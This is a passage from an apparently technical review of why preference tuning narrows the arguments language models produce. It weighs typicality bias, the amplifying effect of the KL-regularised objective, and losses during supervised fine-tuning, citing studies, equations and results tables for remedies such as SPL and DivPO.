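The three-argument example assumed one wording for each argument. Real arguments have a vast number, and this can reverse the result.

Suppose a base model makes one argument 60% of the time, in six equally probable phrasings, and another 40% of the time, in a single phrasing. Each phrasing of the first argument then has a probability of 0.1. At γ = 2, the first argument's weight is 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 and the second's is 0.4² = 0.16. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights become 27% and 73%. At γ = 5, the first argument's share falls below 1%.

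In general, an argument with total probability P, divided equally among N phrasings, has the weight

N · (P/N)^γ = P^γ · N^(1 − γ).

Sharpening favours arguments with a high total probability but penalises those with many phrasings. If two arguments have the same number of phrasings, the penalty cancels and the more common argument gains, as in the table. Otherwise, an argument that usually appears in stock phrases can overtake a more common one that people express in many ways.

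Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) called a related effect *Surface Form Competition*. A model choosing the most probable answer may miss the right concept because that concept's probability is split between two words, such as "computer" and "PC". Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues give an example in which two groups of texts each start with a total probability of 50%. The first group has texts at 10% and 40%, and the second has two texts at 25% each. Squaring every probability and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives the first group 57.6% and the second 42.4%.

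If raters favour predictable prose, that bias would do little for an argument merely because it is common. The probability of a text is the probability of its argument multiplied by the probability of the wording given that argument. In log terms, an argument at 50% has an advantage of only 0.92 over one at 20%, while the wording of a 450-token essay contributes hundreds. With the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 and β = 0.1, the argument's commonness alone would raise its odds by about 1%. The bias would help a common argument if it also tends to come in more predictable sentences. That is plausible for a familiar argument, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this for arguments.

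Their formula fits some other tasks more directly. When they asked models to name a US state, each answer had essentially one wording, so the most likely text was also the most likely answer. When asked directly, the models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas.

Raters may well still trust an argument more because they have heard it before, since schema congruity concerns ideas at least as much as sentences. Average probability per token is a poor way to detect this, and comparing the arguments themselves would be a better test.

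### How automatic evaluators score common arguments

Kim and colleagues ran such a test on the *New York Times* debates, using software instead of human raters. Two of their six evaluators, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, are reward models trained on preference data. Two more use a language model as a judge, with instructions from the MT-Bench and WildBench benchmarks. The fifth has a model rate 15 aspects of argument quality, and the sixth is a reward model for creative writing.

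Kim and colleagues counted an argument as shared if another essay in the same pool made it, and as unique otherwise. In 102 debates, both the human essays and the essays that models wrote when told to be diverse included arguments of each kind. They compared shared-argument essays with unique-argument essays within each pool, so no human essay was compared with a model essay. They also took 550 pairs of essays, from 140 debates, in which a person and a model had made the same main argument. For these pairs, they compared the full essays and also one-sentence summaries of the arguments.

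| Evaluator | Shared argument wins, model essays | Shared argument wins, human essays | Model wins on same argument, essays | Model wins on same argument, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 72.3% | 74.7% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| ArmoRM | 66.3% | 67.0% | 100.0% | 77.5% |
| MT-Bench judge | 69.4% | 64.3% | 89.3% | 86.9% |
| WildBench judge | 64.0% | 70.3% | 89.5% | not tested |
| Argument-quality judge | 63.7% | 62.0% | 96.2% | 62.7% |
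| Creative-writing model | 61.8% | 59.3% | 50.7% | 55.0% |

Every evaluator favoured shared arguments in both pools. Of these twelve results, only the creative-writing model's result for human essays could easily be due to chance.

Each percentage is the share of debates in which essays with shared arguments won most of their pairs against essays without them. The human pool supplied only about eight pairs per debate. A modest but consistent preference for shared arguments could therefore produce Skywork's 74.7%, which is not the chance that an essay with a shared argument would beat one without.

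Better prose in the shared-argument essays does not seem to explain the result. When Skywork scored only a summary of each essay's argument, shared arguments won in 73.6% of debates for human essays and 82.0% for model essays. With ArmoRM, the figures were 68.4% and 63.4%. Another model wrote all the summaries, which removed most differences in style between the original writers. This is more direct evidence of a bias towards common arguments than the HelpSteer test provides.

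Comparisons that hold the argument constant indicate that style matters too. Both general-purpose reward models favoured the model's essay over the person's in every debate that did not end in a tie. Paraphrasing the summaries of human arguments changed the results only somewhat. The share of debates that favoured the model fell from 84% to 78% with Skywork and from 87% to 78% with the MT-Bench judge, but rose from 78% to 85% with ArmoRM. Part of the gap between full essays may arise because the essays are judged as replies to a prompt, and newspaper essays are not written that way.

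A preference for common arguments need not be a bias, because arguments that several writers reach independently may be stronger than those only one writer makes. The argument-quality judge also favoured shared arguments. Kim and colleagues did not match the essays on quality, and they warn that more distinctive arguments are not necessarily better. They also identified shared arguments by looking for matches within a small pool and did not measure the arguments' probability under a base model. Their result is consistent with typicality bias but does not estimate α.

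### Reward models, human raters and trained models

If a reward model such as Skywork or ArmoRM scores common arguments higher on a debate question, optimising a language model against those scores will push it towards common arguments, whatever the reason for the higher scores.

However, what counts as familiar to a reward model can depend on whose writing is the standard. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the version of Skywork that Kim and colleagues used. They found that resembling a particular language model's style can raise or lower an answer's score, so a single positive weight on one base model's log-probability is at best a summary of the effect. Their simple correction, which removes one direction from a reward model's internal activations, worked for biases about length and expressions of uncertainty but not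 for the bias about style.

Automatic evaluators may exaggerate any preference human raters have for typical text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations for which people had already picked the better of two replies. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the replies and compared people's choices with those of six open models. Four of the six favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and a further experiment with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models found the same. For most of the judges, whether they had written the reply themselves made little difference.

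Evidence from human judges further complicates the view that raters reward typical text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two model-written answers to a scientific question. After adjusting for length and citations, they found that an answer's chance of winning rose by 4.2 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in content that its rival lacked. Four language models acting as judges showed the same tendency much more strongly.

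This does not directly contradict typicality bias, because content missing from one rival answer can still be entirely conventional. The judges were also researchers, who may value an extra fact more than other raters would. But people evidently do not always reward an answer for covering the same ground as another, and neither do automatic judges, although they favoured shared arguments in the newspaper debates. Preferences seem to depend on both the task and the kind of novelty.

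It remains to be shown that training on a biased score makes a model narrower. Kim and colleagues scored finished essays but did not train a model on the results. Zhang and colleagues leave the correction of biased reward models to future work. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on ordinary rewards and the other on rewards with the typicality component removed, and then count the arguments each produces. The published evaluator results cannot replace this test because they show which kind of essay won each debate but not by how much, and the effect of training depends on the size of that margin relative to β.

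## The view that the training objective favours the majority answer

Tuning could narrow a model's arguments even if raters had no preference for familiar text. Suppose 60% of raters prefer argument A to argument B because they find it more convincing, and the reference model makes the two arguments equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5. The ideal solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((ln 1.5)/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the tuned model makes argument A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model makes argument A about 98% of the time.

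Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its tuned probability is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to the 100th or the 10th power. Starting from equal odds, the tuned model makes argument A this often:

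| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures assume that the reward model is exact, that training reaches the ideal solution and that nobody has rescaled the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

This calculation extends from single texts to arguments more easily than the one for typicality bias. If every essay for an argument earns the same reward, the number of possible phrasings makes no difference. But some essays for A will be better than others, and a low β favours the essays with the highest scores. Suppose the scores for each argument follow a normal distribution, and A's average is 0.405 higher than B's. At β = 0.1, B would still overtake A if the standard deviation were 0.58 for B's scores and 0.50 for A's.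 A low β therefore concentrates output on the argument with the best-scored essays, which is not always the one that most raters prefer.

### Which answer wins

When there are more than two arguments, the winner may be few people's favourite. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The rule rewards broad acceptability, and critics have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

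Suppose 40% of raters rank hand washing first, moderation second and ritual last, and another 40% rank them in the opposite order. The remaining 20% rank moderation first and split evenly on the other two. Moderation is the least common first choice, but 60% of raters prefer it to hand washing and 60% prefer it to ritual, because the raters who rank one of those first rank the other last. If the reference model makes the three arguments equally often, the tuned model argues for moderation 43% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1.

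Slocum and colleagues extend their result to many answers by using the share of people who like each answer best. That extension requires the rankings to fit the Plackett-Luce statistical model, and the rankings in this example do not. "Majority answer" is therefore a loose name for the answer the objective favours, which is the one that does best in paired comparisons.

The way developers record the judgments can increase the effect. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. A 60/40 split is then recorded as unanimous, and no finite reward gap can fit it perfectly. Separating the raters into groups is difficult because, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out, they may be unlabelled and may each supply only one comparison.

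Whether 98% is too often depends on why the raters disagreed. Amplifying the majority's choice corrects mistakes if the 40% who chose B read carelessly, but it removes an argument that a large minority values if they found B more convincing. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% in the preference dataset they used, and say that much of the disagreement probably reflects random error.

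### The influence of the reference model

The 60/40 example assumes that the reference model makes both arguments equally often, which real models rarely do. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a lopsided reference model distorts the result even when the reward model represents raters perfectly and β = 1. When 60% of raters prefer argument A, a reference model that makes A 90% of the time makes it 93% of the time after tuning. A reference model that makes A only 10% of the time makes it 14% of the time after tuning, so it still mostly produces the argument that most raters rejected.

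In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the tuned model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. To look for the conditions that produce it, they generated two answers to each of many prompts with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models usually assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward models' preferences were much more even.

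This is weak evidence about arguments, because two long answers can have very different probabilities even if they make the same point. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may explain the lopsided pairs.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, rewrite the ideal solution as a comparison between any two answers:

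log[π(A)/π(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β.

If the reference model makes argument A 10% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A, the two terms in the equation cancel at β = 0.405/ln 9, or about 0.18. The tuned model favours the reference model's usual argument when β is higher than this, and the argument most raters prefer when β is lower. It makes both arguments often only when β is near 0.18.

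In a paper presented at ICLR 2026, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings specify a target with a single peak. If two answers have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If the rewards are equal, the tuned model keeps the reference model's proportions. The claim in this second case is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because tuning doesn't reduce the range of answers and only fails to widen a range that was already narrow.

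### Whether the KL penalty causes or restrains the narrowing

Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, instead blame training to maximise average reward and write that the penalty only opposes the collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero.

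That proof is compatible with the table above, where an argument that 20% of raters prefer has a probability of about 0.0001% at β = 0.1. The proof rules out a probability of exactly zero, but a user would almost never see the argument.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare the penalty with. Without any penalty, the ideal solution always gives the answer with the highest reward, so a 51/49 split among raters becomes 100/0. By that standard the KL penalty restrains the narrowing. The complaint that it causes narrowing makes sense in comparison with a penalty that encourages variety without favouring the reference model's usual answers. Slocum and colleagues make this comparison by splitting the penalty in two:

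−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model, which is higher when its output is more spread out. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the tuned model produces text to which the reference model assigns low probability. A single weight, β, applies to both terms. Lowering β gives the reward more influence but also weakens the entropy term, which protects variety. If developers raise β instead, the tuned model stays closer to the reference model.

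Other researchers blame the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. The usual version averages over the tuned model's answers, while the alternative, forward KL, averages over the reference model's answers and so penalises the tuned model for dropping any of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that this choice is key to preserving diversity when models are trained on checkable tasks, and that it has been neglected. GX-Chen and colleagues find that forward KL can also specify a target with a single peak, and Xiao and colleagues calculate that changing the divergence leaves the reference model's bias in place. Both results concern ideal solutions, so forward KL may still help a model that cannot reach its target exactly, the case that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises.

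### Narrowing during training

The ideal solution cannot explain every experimental result. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. The ideal solution would have kept the model's starting odds between the two numbers. With the ordinary KL penalty, in all but one run the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which it had already favoured. Unless the starting odds were extreme, the training process must have added to the narrowing.

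Sinha and colleagues offer an explanation. In their simplified model of training, the odds between two answers change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives one good answer 50% of the time, another good answer 30% of the time and bad answers the other 20%, with a reward of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the first has a product of 0.10 and the second 0.06, so the more common answer pulls ahead even though it is no better.

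The result holds only if some answers are bad, because if every reward were equal, all the advantages would be zero and training would change nothing. It also assumes training on reward alone. A KL penalty works against the reward's effect, and with a fixed β the odds stay finite in the ideal solution.

Sinha and colleagues correct the imbalance by dividing each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs, which in theory makes its final probability proportional to its reward. This works well when rewards have a natural zero. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged, yet under this method it would make the answers' final probabilities almost equal.

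*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that repeated rounds of preference tuning can collapse the variety of a model's answers if developers choose the sampled answers and the reference model carelessly. *ECHO* (2026) traces a collapse in vocabulary to a shift in the model's internal activations that occurs with both preferred and rejected answers. Training compares the two, so it barely penalises a shift they share. The model can still rank answers well while its own writing deteriorates.

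### Changing the entropy term

If the objective causes the narrowing, changing it should restore variety without new raters or new preference data. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives entropy its own weight, written η here, and leaves β to control the cross-entropy. The ideal solution becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/η) · exp(r(x, y)/η).

When η equals β, this is the standard solution. With η = 1 and a small β, the model follows the raters' split closely and the reference model has little influence. The table shows how often the tuned model makes argument A when 60% of raters prefer it.

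| Reference model | Standard, β = 1 | Standard, β = 0.1 | SPL, η = 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50% of the time | 60% | 98.3% | 60% |
| A 90% of the time | 93.1% | 99.8% | 65.1% |
| A 10% of the time | 14.3% | 86.5% | 54.6% |

The cross-entropy part of the KL penalty is still necessary. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the whole penalty with an entropy term, OPT-1.3B produced largely meaningless text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. They then applied the entropy term only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model. This reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The mismatch is calculated from probabilities for pairs of texts, so it does not measure whether the models made more arguments.

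Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with SPL, then compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. They raised DPO's temperature to vary its answers more. SPL still offered the better trade-off in all nine combinations of a diversity measure and a quality measure, and in six of them when they added other sampling rules to DPO. Quality fell as η rose, however, and the best results came from values well below the one that would match the raters' proportions.

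Their mathematics experiment shows the drawback more clearly. They set η only 10% above β, trained another Mistral model and tested it on school-level problems.

| Problems solved | DPO | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems, one attempt | 34.2% | 24.3% |
| Easy problems, 128 attempts | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Hard problems, one attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Hard problems, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Variety helped when the model could try a hard problem many times, but it made a single answer to an easy problem noticeably worse. A request for one essay also gives the model a single attempt, although an unusual argument, unlike a wrong sum, is not a mistake.

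The experiment that came closest to testing contested questions used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online test of political opinions. Slocum and colleagues generated 32 answers to each statement and had another model rate how much each answer agreed with the statement. With η at twice β, the answers took more varied positions than those from a model trained with standard DPO. This is direct evidence that the objective affects the range of opinions, but the ratings measure only agreement, so two answers that agree with a statement for different reasons count as the same.

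### Training on rare good answers

Another remedy keeps the DPO formula but changes the training examples. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate a pool of answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead uses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred example and the most typical of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. It can identify unusual answers by their low probability under the model, by their rare words or by using another model as a judge.

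They first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward. When both methods trained on fresh samples at each step, unique entries made up 8.5% of the valid output from 10,000 attempts after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. Scores from the reward model ArmoRM were about the same (0.139 and 0.141).

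The original model's figure was 24.1%, but this exaggerates how much variety DPO removed. The share of unique entries tends to fall as the number of valid answers grows, and only 45.5% of the original model's answers had the right format, compared with almost all of the DPO model's. Even so, the DPO model produced fewer different names, about 1,160 in nearly 10,000 valid answers, compared with about 1,390 in roughly 4,550 for the original model. Since all valid answers earned the same reward, this loss is further evidence of narrowing that the ideal solution does not predict.

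In another task, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At one setting, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average quality score.

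DivPO's advantage over DPO shrank in full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave the word lists to the original Llama model and had it write a paragraph from each. The stories based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and scored 2.3% lower for quality. Different words can express the same idea, so none of these results shows that DivPO would bring back a missing argument.

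GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the rewards of good but improbable answers so that the optimal model would give all good answers equal probability. The evidence that MARA widens the range of ideas is mixed. In their test on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an average of 3.88 distinct kinds of answer per question, and the two versions of MARA produced 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. Both versions also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But the variety in meaning, measured with embeddings, was no better than after ordinary training and remained below that of the original model.

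### Separating the objective from typicality bias

Typicality bias is an explanation of why raters' choices produce a reward gap, while the view in this section concerns what training does with that gap. Recruiting raters who represent the whole population would not stop the objective from amplifying the gap. The 60/40 split in the first example could come from a representative survey, and tuning at β = 0.1 would still turn it into 98/2. Conversely, an objective that reproduced raters' choices exactly would also reproduce any preference they had for familiar text.

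A successful change to the objective cannot by itself show whether the objective or rater bias caused the narrowing. If raters have a typicality bias of weight α, SPL makes the probabilities of equally good answers proportional to their reference probabilities raised to the power (α + β)/η. When α and β are both 0.1, the standard objective (η = β) gives an exponent of 2. Raising η to 0.2 lowers the exponent to 1 and restores the reference model's proportions, even though the reward is as biased as before. DivPO cannot distinguish the two explanations either, because it trains against typical text and would counteract either cause.

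Questions on which most raters prefer the less common argument would be more informative. If the objective amplifies the majority preference, the tuned model should mostly produce that argument, as in the last row of the SPL table, where standard tuning at β = 0.1 raises argument A from 10% to 86.5%. If tuned models still mostly produced the common argument, the cause would more likely be the reference model or a reward that does not reflect raters' choices.

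Researchers could also run the test proposed for typicality bias under both the standard objective and SPL, using ordinary and corrected rewards with each. If correcting the reward restored the missing arguments under the standard objective, typicality bias would be the main cause. If the arguments returned only when the objective changed, even with corrected rewards, amplification would be the main cause. None of these studies trained all four versions or counted the arguments in a tuned model's essays.

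## The view that much variety is lost before preference tuning

If SFT has already reduced a model to a few arguments, typicality bias and the preference-tuning objective can remove little more. Researchers can check this by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at each stage of training. But companies often keep checkpoints and training methods private, and the best-known early account of mode collapse misidentified the training method used.

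### Early comparisons

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as janus, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. In it, janus compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, with davinci, a GPT-3 base model. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and gave most of the words in that reply very high probabilities, often above 99%. Even after janus rewrote the opening of the reply, the model usually still concluded that each individual must decide. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it gave 97 far more often than any other number, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly.

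The post originally blamed RLHF. Later that month, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning that OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different method. This method, which OpenAI called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for quality.

This correction rules out reinforcement learning as the cause in this case, but not human preferences. FeedME is a form of supervised fine-tuning, but labellers had selected many of the examples. If they liked noncommittal answers, training on their selections would have passed that preference on to the model.

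The numbers also don't fit a simple version of typicality bias, which would sharpen the base model's distribution, making its most likely answers more common without changing their order. janus found that the order of the numbers, ranked by probability, in text-davinci-002 appeared unrelated to their order in davinci or in code-davinci-002, which was more likely its real base model.

A March 2023 follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not concentrate its answers on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently spread its choices more evenly than the tuned models did.

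One commenter objected that next-token probabilities can miss repetition of ideas. The objection drew on an example in the original post, in which OpenAI trained a model too hard to produce positive text and it steered every story to a wedding party. Such a model could have many options for each next word and still always reach the same ending. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

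Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured the variety of whole outputs in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at β = 0.05, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied substantially less after RLHF than after SFT. The RLHF models also handled unfamiliar kinds of input better, so Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and diversity.

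Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the result did not extend to general instructions, where Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. One possible reason is that the SFT model for that task was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, so it was already imitating a model trained with RLHF. The comparison also started from the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much of the base model's variety SFT had removed.

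### Writing essays with a base model or a tuned one

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied argumentative essays and included a base model, GPT-3. They hired 38 experienced writers and used ten questions from a *New York Times* series for students, such as which things students learn at school are most important. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics, one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order. The study collected 300 essays, ten for each topic in each condition.

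Writers using either model pressed a key to get five suggested continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject. They asked for suggestions about nine times per essay (the minimum was five) and accepted about 70% of the time. GPT-3 supplied 36% of the characters in its essays and InstructGPT 32%, so the two models had similar opportunities to influence the writers.

Another model then summarised each essay in about seven key points. Padmakumar and He grouped similar points using Rouge-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences, to estimate what share were unique.

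| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Unique key points, stricter matching | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Unique key points, looser matching | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less varied than those people wrote with GPT-3 or alone. The latter two groups did not differ significantly in variety.

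Padmakumar and He looked for the source of the similarity by matching each key point to the sentence it most resembled and attributing it to the writer or the model, whichever had supplied most of that sentence. InstructGPT's points were more alike than GPT-3's, while the writers' own points were about equally varied with either model. The essays became more alike because the writers accepted InstructGPT's text, and the writers don't seem to have changed their own ideas to fit it. InstructGPT's five suggestions already resembled one another more than GPT-3's did (0.20 versus 0.11 on the same similarity scale).

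The effect is small, and Rouge-L is a crude measure of how much arguments differ. It can count one argument in two wordings as two points, and wording from the question can make two different points look alike. Essays written with InstructGPT repeated phrases from the questions especially often. GPT-3's figures in the table all fall between those in the other two columns, so a larger study might have found that GPT-3 also had a slight effect.

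The experiment also can't show which training stage, if any, caused the difference between the two models. "InstructGPT" here was text-davinci-003, whose training included more than RLHF, and "GPT-3" was davinci, which was not the base model for text-davinci-003. The difference could come from SFT, RLHF or the newer base model.

### How much each stage removes

Zhang and colleagues asked successive checkpoints of one model line, Tülu 3, to write poems. With a direct request, the diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT accounts for 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost, or about 70%. But SFT removed 54% of the base model's score and DPO removed 48% of what remained, so the two stages were nearly equal in proportional terms. Counting points favours the view that the earlier stage is responsible, because if two stages each halve a model's variety, whichever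 comes first removes 50 points out of 100 and the other removes only 25.

The most detailed comparison of stages is the April 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They form three lines from one base model:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. They learned from about 2.3 million examples by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
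- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

For each of 15 tasks, the researchers gave the models between 164 and 817 prompts and drew 16 answers to each. Their main measure was the average distance in meaning between answers, calculated from embeddings after removing any written reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points. PRISM, a dataset for studying subjective and multicultural preferences, is the task closest to the newspaper debates. (Rounding explains the small mismatches.)

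| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |

The Think line supports the view that most variety is lost before preference tuning. The Instruct line's loss is more evenly divided on average, but on PRISM most of it also occurred by the end of SFT. Sampling settings do not explain losses this large. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the 1.0 recommended for the base model, but this reduced the base model's variety by only 11%.

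### Contested questions and removed errors

Among 16 answers to a PRISM prompt, the base model gave the equivalent of 4.6 different ones, while the final Think and Instruct models both gave 1.6. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives that such questions require. That is plausible, but the loss isn't limited to contested questions. The Think line lost about as much variety on short news summaries, where perspective matters much less.

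Another measure suggests that some disagreement survived. Software estimated whether sentences from two answers implied or contradicted each other, on a scale where scores above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh implications. The score on PRISM was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for the final Think model and 0.95 for the final Instruct model. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the Think model's answers defended different positions or were simply inconsistent. The software also compared sentences by position, the first with the first and the second with the second, which is a poor way to find opposing claims in answers that averaged more than 700 words.

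Some of the base model's variety was probably worth losing. A judge model preferred the final Think model's PRISM answers to the base model's 94% of the time, and it preferred the final Instruct model's answers to the base model's 91% of the time.

PRISM has no answer key, but six of the other tasks allow automatic checking. For these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all answers and among correct answers only. If variety falls overall but not among correct answers, training has only removed mistakes. If it also falls among correct answers, the model has stopped giving some good answers too.

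| Task | Share of the lost variety that was also lost among correct answers |
|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |

On grade-school mathematics, for example, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and they amounted to 1.7 different solutions. About 15 of the Think model's answers were correct, but they amounted to only 1.3 different solutions.

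IFEval is the most like essay writing of the six, because an answer that obeys the constraints can otherwise contain almost anything. Its high figure suggests that on open-ended requests, removing errors explains only a small part of the loss of variety. But IFEval counts any answer that follows the instructions as correct, even if it is dull or confused.

### What the stage losses leave open

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data, not just the method, shapes where variety disappears. The contrast between Think and Instruct supports this less firmly than the averages suggest, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of its variety, not from the base model. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, and the second round recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed.

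So SFT can widen a model's output as well as narrow it, although the second round narrowed it further on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. We don't know how varied Instruct would have been without the first round. The two lines also differ in their teachers, in the style of their examples and in whether those examples include reasoning. An experiment that changed only the number of teachers would better test whether having just two caused the steep loss.

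DPO had a small effect in the Think line partly because little variety remained after SFT. It removed about a tenth of what was left. In the Instruct line it removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37%, almost the same proportion as the 38% lost by the end of SFT. The result was similar for the Tülu 3 poems. Where SFT leaves a fair amount of variety, preference tuning can still remove a large share of it.

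The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this does not prove that SFT and DPO cause nearly all the loss. The RL-Zero models also changed less in other ways, and training that barely changes a model will preserve its variety whatever the method. They solved between 50% and 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge rated their stories about level with the base model's.

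A small DPO effect in this study is also weak evidence against typicality bias in human raters, because much of the preference data came from models. The Think line's pairs match a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and GPT models judged some of the Instruct line's pairs.

Even when SFT has a large effect, preference tuning may still have contributed to it. Olmo 3's developers used GPT-4's answers as examples, and GPT-4 had already gone through RLHF. If RLHF had narrowed those answers, Olmo 3 would learn the narrower range by imitation, before any preference tuning of its own.

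### Chat templates and written reasoning

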